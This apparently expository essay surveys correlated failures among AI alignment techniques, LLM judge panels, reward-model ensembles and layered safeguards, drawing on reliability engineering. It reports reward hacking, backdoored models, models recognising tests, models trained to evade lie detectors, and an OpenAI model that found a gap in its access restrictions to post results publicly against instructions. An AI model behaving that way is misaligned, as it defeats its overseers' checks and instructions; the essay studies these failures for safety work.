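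Littlewood and Rushby give an example of a mistake common to a system and its monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the warning computer blocked its alarms unless both control computers had failed. The mistaken judgment that one control computer was still working therefore both stopped the fuel transfer and suppressed the alarm. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

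An assessor who does not want to estimate C can use bounds that hold for any dependence between the two estimates. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how weak these bounds can be. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². The system's expected pfd could still be about 0.05, because both 5% doubts might concern the same situation, in which A always fails and B is certainly imperfect.

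If the assessor can also rule out values above 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻¹ for B, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper prints 10⁻⁵, apparently because of an error in one term.) Firm upper limits are therefore very valuable, but the assessor needs separate evidence to justify them.

Another of their results, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", is easier to use. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both claims are true, whatever the dependence between them, and therefore that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This does not limit how unsafe the system may be in the other 15% of cases.

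Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, finds a problem with assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The assumption is cautious only while neither channel has failed. If A fails a test that B passes, the assumption implies that B is perfect, because an imperfect B would have failed too. The assessor would then have to conclude from one failure of A that the system can never fail, which is absurd. An assessor who has seen a channel fail therefore needs a model in which an imperfect B can succeed where A fails.

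### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Assessors also diversify their evidence. A multi-legged argument supports one safety claim with two or more separate lines of evidence, in the hope that a weakness in one will not affect the others. In the safety case for Sizewell B's primary protection system, one leg concerned the quality of the development process and the other direct examination and testing of the finished system.

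Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain why a second leg can be worth more than additional evidence of the same kind. After 4,603 failure-free tests, an assessor has 1% doubt that the pfd is below 10⁻³, provided that the tests were realistic and the oracle was right. If there is a 1% chance that one of these assumptions is false, and the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false in that case, the total doubt is

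0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02.

More tests can reduce the first term, but the total cannot fall below 0.01. A mathematical proof might help, because it does not depend on the choice of test demands.

Two arguments that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99% if they were independent in a way that allowed their 10% doubts to be multiplied. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this is unlikely. They mention a study of published values for physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century even though they checked each other's work around the world.

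Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculate the effect for a proof and a set of tests. The proof shows that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. The tests rely on an oracle, which may also be wrong, quite possibly because the people who wrote the specification also wrote the oracle, with the same misunderstanding. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes the proof if the specification is wrong, and passes the tests if the oracle is wrong.

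In one example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. If the proof succeeds and the program passes every test, the doubt that its probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³ is 0.12 based on the proof alone, 0.074 based on the tests alone and 0.062 based on both. Adding the proof to the tests therefore reduces the doubt by only a sixth. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would give 0.009.

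In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, the doubt is 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both. They say the oracle is more likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong, but the probabilities they list imply the opposite. Their formula also gives the results for other relationships between these two errors if the overall probability of each stays the same.

| Errors in the specification and the oracle | Doubt from proof | Doubt from tests | Doubt from both |
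|---|---|---|---|
| Tend not to occur together (as published) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Unrelated | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| Tend to occur together | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

With the more plausible positive relationship, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. Multiplication would give about 0.015 in every row. That figure is wrong even when the two kinds of error are unrelated, because both legs concern the same program, and a wrong specification both makes the program more likely to be bad and makes the proof worthless.

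Good test results can even reduce confidence in a program. Littlewood and Wright used a numerical search to find a case in which an assessor is initially 99.6% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, but only 67% confident after the program passes 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected a fairly good program that would fail about seven of the tests. Seeing no failures raises the assessor's probability that the test oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. If the oracle is wrong, the specification probably is too, and the assessor expects a program written from a wrong specification to be poor. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts have beliefs like these.

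Researchers are still developing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method based on how an argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones.

AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system will not enable serious cyberattacks. For the argument to hold, every claim in that part has to be true, so doubts accumulate. For example, if an argument needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is about a 60% chance that all of them are. According to the paper, high confidence in each claim will probably be very hard to reach, especially where it depends on predictions. The paper suggests that several diverse sub-arguments for the same claim might help.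 If Littlewood and Wright's model is a guide, the gain would depend heavily on which assumptions those sub-arguments share.

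## Which causes of failure alignment techniques share

Nuclear analysts have records of how often two generators have failed together, but alignment researchers have no comparable records for their techniques. Without such records, Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat a technique, then used reasoning to judge which conditions threaten which techniques.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

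The techniques range from standard practice to proposals that nobody has yet used to build a leading system:

- Training on human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly.
- Training on AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's answers, in the hope that it will end up better than the supervisor.
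- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alter them to change its behaviour.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
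- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, developers train a new system to reproduce the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

The conditions are:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept what safety costs them, such as a less capable product.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training.
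- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training, but what it has learned leads to harmful behaviour in new situations.

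In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
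| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five conditions under which they can fail. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the fact that all three first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it using judgements of its answers. Human feedback avoids the risk of collusion only because it involves no second AI system. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

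Among the five techniques that are cheap or moderately expensive, debate and representation engineering share the fewest causes of failure, with only dangerous generalisation in common. Scientist AI overlaps even less with representation engineering, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies may not want to build it.

Dung and Mai's table does not fully match their explanations in the text, and they left the differences in place when they published the paper in July 2026. In the text, they describe capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but they mark this as unclear in the table. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. Going by the text, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two. That would undermine their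 claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest, since representation engineering has only two.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each condition has a 5% chance of holding, independently of the others, and a technique fails exactly when at least one of its conditions holds. The 5% figure is invented, and the example counts "unclear" as "no".

Any of five conditions can defeat human feedback. If each occurs independently with probability 5%, human feedback fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five conditions plus collusion, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. Multiplying these probabilities, as if the two techniques failed independently, would give a 6.0% chance that both fail. But anything that defeats human feedback also defeats AI feedback, so the chance that both fail is 22.6%. Adding AI feedback to human feedback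 therefore does not reduce the chance of failure.

Debate fails 22.6% of the time and representation engineering 9.75%, so the rule predicts 2.2% for the pair. They fail together if dangerous generalisation occurs. They also fail together if it doesn't, but early deception defeats representation engineering while one of debate's four other conditions defeats debate. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.059.

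| Techniques | Multiplication rule | Actual chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and AI feedback | 6.0% | 22.6% |
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong | 7.0% | 26.5% |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | 2.2% | 9.75% |
| Debate and representation engineering | 2.2% | 5.9% |

The failures of debate and representation engineering are still not independent, but using both is much safer than using either alone. Adding human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training would leave the chance of joint failure at 5.9%, because anything that makes representation engineering fail also makes those three fail. Halving the chance of dangerous generalisation would reduce the chance of joint failure to about 3.4%.

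### How far to trust the matrix

The matrix records the judgement of two experts, and no one has measured the correlations it implies. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say both lists are incomplete. They also left out monitoring and testing, which many developers would want to combine with these techniques.

A single entry can substantially change the joint failure probability. Debate counts as safe from early deception because mathematical results show that honest debaters win under idealised assumptions, but Dung and Mai acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice. If early deception can defeat debate too, then debate fails whenever representation engineering does and adds no protection. In the example, their joint failure probability rises from 5.9% to 9.75%. Debate also adds no protection if early deception only ever occurs when evaluation is hard, which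 is possible because the conditions need not be independent.

Dung and Mai also use "yes" in a weaker sense than in the example, for any non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques that share a condition may not both fail when it occurs. Suppose that dangerous generalisation is the only threat, that it has a 5% chance of occurring, and that each technique then fails with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Each technique fails 1% of the time overall. Both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2%, which is twenty times the result of the multiplication rule but only a fifth of the failure probability of one technique. Techniques that share a condition therefore don't fail independently overall, but adding the second can still reduce the risk.

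Finally, developers may not be able to combine the techniques they want. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but today's models learn most of their abilities before alignment training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on fitting debate into the usual training process.

Techniques that look different may also work in much the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but others later found that the two have similar effects.

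### Language models make the same mistakes

Several of the techniques use one AI system to teach or check another. They work better if the two systems make different mistakes, and researchers can measure how much the mistakes differ.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

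Some of this agreement is unsurprising because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, so random choice is a low baseline. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after allowing for shared companies and similar sizes. On the smaller leaderboard, the agreement rate was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing models from different companies may therefore do little to reduce shared errors if all the models are accurate.

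*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark study, reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on at least 81% of questions by chance if they are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The measure is

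(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Goel and colleagues measured how similar AI models' mistakes are. Their measure is zero if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one if they always agree with complete confidence. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

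### When models judge models

Training on AI feedback depends on a model that can recognise another model's bad answers. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of others as right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

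This is a particular problem for AI feedback because developers sometimes build the judge and the system in training from the same model. The judge may then approve the mistakes it should catch.

Similarity between models also seems to limit weak-to-strong training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes had differed more from its supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). The correlation shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the two models' difference in accuracy. That is still evidence that larger models learn more from supervisors that make different mistakes, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

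One remedy is to use a panel of judges. Researchers often summarise a panel by its effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. If ρ is zero, every judge counts in full. If ρ is 0.4, even a very large panel is worth no more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 independent judges.

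*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Their main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People disagree about some items, so a "wrong" answer is not always a clear mistake. But human disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

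The next table compares this panel with three others. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel that checks product data in online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studies judges, including GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, that choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
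| *SynthAVE*, several models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This factor is large partly because their errors are rare. Two judges that each err 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. A developer who keeps only the answers on which both agree would still remove about 40% of one judge's errors, but would also discard some correct judgements.

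A panel can be useful even when its effective number is low. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members, although its 21 set-ups were worth fewer than three independent judges. Models from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for models from different families, so adding a family helped more than adding a prompt. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were also much less accurate, and adding five of them to six leading judges gave a vote that was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% that the three leading models achieved by themselves.

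An average correlation can also hide the failures that matter most. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations do not determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question, and models A, B and C each get two kinds wrong. If A fails on kinds 1 and 2, B on 1 and 3, and C on 1 and 4, every pair fails together on a quarter of the questions, and so do all three. If C fails on kinds 2 and 3 instead, every pair still fails together on a quarter of the questions, but the three never all fail together.

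Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated a weakness shared by only some of the judges. They altered the answer key so that the majority was wrong on items where the vulnerable judges agreed. As they altered more items, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges appeared more independent. But by the end, only 79% of the panel's most confident verdicts were right.

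### Training against several reward models

Training on human feedback usually involves a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score the answers of the model being trained. That model may find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so an answer that exploits a flaw in one of them scores lower overall.

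Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which changed both the starting values and the sample of text. They then turned each one into five reward models, again with different seeds. In one test, they used reward models to choose the best of many summaries and measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one. This happened 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five.

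Greater diversity therefore helped, but five kinds of reward hacking remained. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers people had rated. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

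Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a model's answers far from the examples that people rated, into areas where all the reward models make the same error. Training makes mistakes that score highly increasingly common, much as an opponent would by searching for hard inputs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later reached much the same result when it trained a model on mathematics problems using the judgements of several models instead of the correct answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the panel's score kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge.

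Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit by dividing each evaluator's error into a part that all the evaluators share and a part of its own. If there are J evaluators and the individual parts are independent,

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J.

If the shared and independent parts of each evaluator's error both have a variance of 1, a single evaluator has an error variance of 2. Averaging four evaluators reduces it to 1.25, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.01. Adding more evaluators cannot reduce it below 1, the variance of the shared part, just as shared causes limit the benefit of redundancy in the beta factor model.

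Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors they don't share. If all of them overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores will still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot distinguish such a shared error from a real difference in quality, so developers need an outside check, such as answers they can verify.

Choosing from more candidate answers also makes the remaining error more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the chosen answer's score can overstate its quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates. Choosing from 32 candidates instead of two raises that limit by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their tests with real models, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

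They also compared evaluators on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Choosing answers by the average of five evaluators' scores gave a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than single evaluators achieved on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. The averaged scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than single evaluators' scores did. The ensemble therefore helped even though its members' errors were far from independent. However, the model that wrote the answers was small and usually wrong, so these percentages may not apply to stronger models.

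### Models that can recognise a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests. Every method that relies on its test behaviour could then give a reassuring result for the same reason, however different the methods look.

Suppose that developers have three checks, each of which has a 90% chance of exposing an unsafe model that behaves normally. If these chances are independent, such a model passes all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises all the tests and behaves well in them. The probability that it passes becomes

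0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101,

about a hundred times higher. A fourth check of the same kind would lower it only to 0.1001. A check that does not depend on behaviour in tests, such as monitoring the model in real use, would lower it to about 0.05 even if it caught only half of the unsafe models.

Test awareness could contribute to two of the conditions in Dung and Mai's matrix, early deception and dangerous generalisation. A deceptive model might use signs of a test to decide when to behave well. A model with no plan to deceive could also learn to behave well only in situations that look like training. Either condition can defeat human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering. A cause that makes both more likely would weaken the example's assumption that the conditions are independent.

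Several alignment techniques can fail to remove misbehaviour that depends on a cue. In an experiment cited by Dung and Mai, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Training on human feedback, examples of good answers and deliberately difficult prompts did not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. The researchers planted the backdoor, so the experiment does not show that models develop such behaviour on their own. But a model that recognised tests would need no special trigger, because it could misbehave whenever it saw no sign of a test.

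Test awareness would also make it harder to measure whether techniques fail independently. If developers ran two techniques through the same tests, a model that recognised the tests would show few failures with either technique and probably no coincident failures. As in Butler and Finelli's example of a long test without a coincident failure, developers might take this as evidence of independence even if the techniques share a weakness that the tests cannot expose.

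## Where the engineering lessons hold for alignment and where they do not

Much of the engineering advice applies to alignment. Developers should not multiply failure probabilities without evidence that the failures are independent, and they should expect extra safeguards to add little once shared causes account for most failures. But a capable AI system might search for gaps in its safeguards and change in response to inspection, which reactor equipment doesn't do.

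### Coupling factors among alignment techniques

A nuclear engineer who wants to know whether two pumps could fail together starts by listing what they share. Developers can do the same for alignment techniques. The last column of this table gives only examples, and nobody has measured how much they help.

| Coupling factor | How one fault could affect several techniques | A difference developers could impose |
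|---|---|---|
| Base model | A bad tendency learned before alignment training affects every system built from the model | Build the checker from another base model |
| Training data | Models learn the same errors from the same text | Add checks that do not learn from text, such as fixed rules |
| Human raters | Raters reward the same convincing mistakes in every task | Use separate groups with different expertise |
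| Test suites | A weakness that no test covers survives every technique | Write a suite for each technique and run all of them on each |
| Developer | The same staff rely on one mistaken assumption throughout | Let an outside team choose some of the checks |
| Deadline | Staff cut short their work on every layer at once | Reserve time for the final checks in advance |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) makes a similar list for AI systems that write, defend and test software. Under engineering standards, a checker's independence usually depends on its technical methods, management and funding. Ghanem points out that two organisations could differ in all three and still license the same model.

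Models from different vendors share errors in forecasting, as they do on multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, though that figure comes from earlier research on other questions. Changing the architecture may not remove shared errors either, according to a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues.

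### Imposing a different method

A check that works in a different way seems more promising. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

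Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers,

ln(probability that all miss) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. Two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score 1.

| Pair | Individual miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
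| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The rules missed more actions than either model did, but adding them to the first model cut its misses by a factor of eight, while adding a second model halved them. Pairs of judges from different companies were about as dependent as pairs from the same company.

Improving one safeguard does not always improve the whole system. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

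The near-independence of failures between rules and models may not hold elsewhere. On another research team's risky commands, all the safeguards missed most cases, and the failures of rules and models were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Yang's safeguards also block actions rather than change a model's goals, so they provide only indirect evidence about alignment techniques.

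### Debate and representation engineering as a pair

In Dung and Mai's matrix, debate and representation engineering share only one cause of failure, but a developer who combines them could introduce several others.

Suppose the developer trains a model through debate, then finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to honesty and strengthens it. To save money, the developer might replace the human judge in most debates with a reward model, a possibility Dung and Mai discuss. If the reward model and the debaters share a base model, they may all accept the same false argument. A reward model built from a different base model would remove that shared source of error, but it might still have learned the same mistake from public text.

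Human labels could also cause both techniques to fail together. To find the honesty pattern, researchers need examples of honest and dishonest statements. If the people who label these examples also judge the debates, the model might learn to win debates by repeating a false belief they hold, and the honesty pattern might treat that belief as honest. The developer could instead take the examples from questions whose answers someone can check, such as calculations or records of past events.

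The next step is to measure the overlap. Suppose the developer tests 10,000 questions with known answers. A version of the model with only debate training answers 500 dishonestly, and one with only representation engineering answers 400 dishonestly. If the failures were independent, the two versions would share about 20 of them. If they actually share 120, that is six times as many as independence predicts. But the version with representation engineering still answers honestly on 380 of the 500 questions that the debate version fails, so there is still a good case for trying both.

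The developer also has to test a model that has had both treatments. Strengthening the honesty pattern changes the model that debate produced, so it might correct more than 380 failures or undo some of what debate achieved. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards separately and end to end, and this interaction is a good reason to do so.

Ghanem suggests a useful measure for pairs in which one system checks another. It is the checker's miss rate on the first system's errors, divided by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. Suppose a detector based on the honesty pattern misses 10% of false statements written by other people, but 30% of the false statements that win debates. The ratio is 3, so the detector is three times as likely to miss the errors that debate lets through. Testing the detector only on other people's statements would make the pair look safer than it is.

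### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The probability models assume that demands arrive at random, in proportions that engineers can estimate. But a person trying to misuse an AI model will look for inputs that its safeguards handle badly, and a misaligned system could do the same if it were capable enough.

In the earlier 1% example, each version failed on hard demands with probability 0.1, but hard demands were rare, so the two versions failed together with probability 10⁻⁴. If an opponent selects only hard demands, that probability rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻², a hundred times as high. Adding the second version still makes failure ten times less likely, as before, but each version is now far less reliable.

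Independent failures can also be worthless as protection when an opponent chooses the demands. Suppose 1% of demands are hard for each of two methods, and the two sets overlap only as much as chance would produce, so one demand in 10,000 is hard for both. The methods fail independently on random demands, but an opponent can choose the ones that are hard for both.

| Hard demands of the two methods | Joint failure, random demands | Joint failure, demands chosen by an opponent |
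|---|---|---|
| The same 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Overlap by chance | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| No overlap | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent, whether a shared weakness exists and how hard it is to find matter much more than how often it comes up in ordinary use. This strengthens the case for requiring different methods, but a low rate of coincident failures in random tests is not enough to show that the methods share no weakness.

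The chosen-input figure of 10⁻² is for a single attempt. If an opponent makes 100 attempts and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. However, failed attempts can give the opponent away. Suppose each one has a 50% chance of triggering an alarm that stops the opponent for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%,

however long the opponent is willing to continue. A reactor safeguard gets no such help from a flood. Developers who investigate blocked attempts can therefore gain much more from layers than those who only block them.

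In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a group of seven misuse safeguards against an adaptive opponent. They point out that developers often confuse three questions: whether an opponent can get the same harmful material past each safeguard, possibly with a different input each time; whether two safeguards fail on the same input; and whether an opponent can get past the assembled system. Answering the first two does not settle the third.

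In one experiment, the combined safeguards failed more often than expected from their separate results, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The best safeguard reduced one automated opponent's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different opponent with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against it 19% of the time. Developers therefore can't treat a safeguard's miss rate as fixed, because it depends on the opponent.

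Much of the overlap between safeguards came from some harmful requests being easier to fulfil than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an unprotected model twice, which requests succeeded in one run correlated at 0.62 with which succeeded in the other. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The study used two small, older models, so the numbers may not apply to current systems, but those systems still need to be tested with their safeguards combined.

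A system can behave like an opponent without having a hidden goal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. It was told to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its external access, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up. Persistence on an ordinary task was enough to turn a rare gap in a safeguard into a failure.

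### When training changes what a detector can catch

Unlike a pump, a model can learn from its inspections. If developers use a detector's results to train the model, it may stop doing what the detector looks for or learn to do it in ways the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it teaches the model to evade the detector. They built a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, and a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, which they used to help label the training examples. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, to represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless they know it is a lie.

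If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, the average score for lying is

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

Lying scores higher on average than honesty only if d is below one third. A detector that catches 90% of the lies in a test set has an average detection rate well above that threshold, but it may miss some kinds of lie entirely. If the model finds a kind that the detector never catches, each such lie scores 2 and training encourages more of them.

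Some of Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade the detector, giving deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, when trained with a method that lets a model try out many answers of its own. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour was strong enough. With another method, which trains the model on a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training against a detector can therefore work, but the experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more ways to evade the detector.

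If a developer trains a model with a lie detector and later uses the same detector as the final check, the two safeguards are not independent. Any lie that survived training because the detector missed it will probably pass the final check too. The obvious remedy is to keep a second detector out of training for the final check, preferably one that works differently.

Even a reserved detector loses some of its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose it catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, about 1.1% of the models that pass are deceptive. If 90% of runs do, about 47% of the models that pass are deceptive. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but repeated training gives deceptive models many more chances to pass in the second. A developer who sees many failures should therefore look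 for their cause before retraining.

The problem also affects debate and representation engineering. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering may teach a model to deceive more effectively, especially when developers combine it with further training. If developers use the honesty pattern to help decide who wins debates, it is no longer a separate check on the result.

### Failures that nobody records

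Alignment developers have no public equivalent of the nuclear industry's failure reports. OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a few failures in useful detail, but it omits the total number of failures and the number of tasks the model attempted, so nobody could calculate an alpha factor from it.

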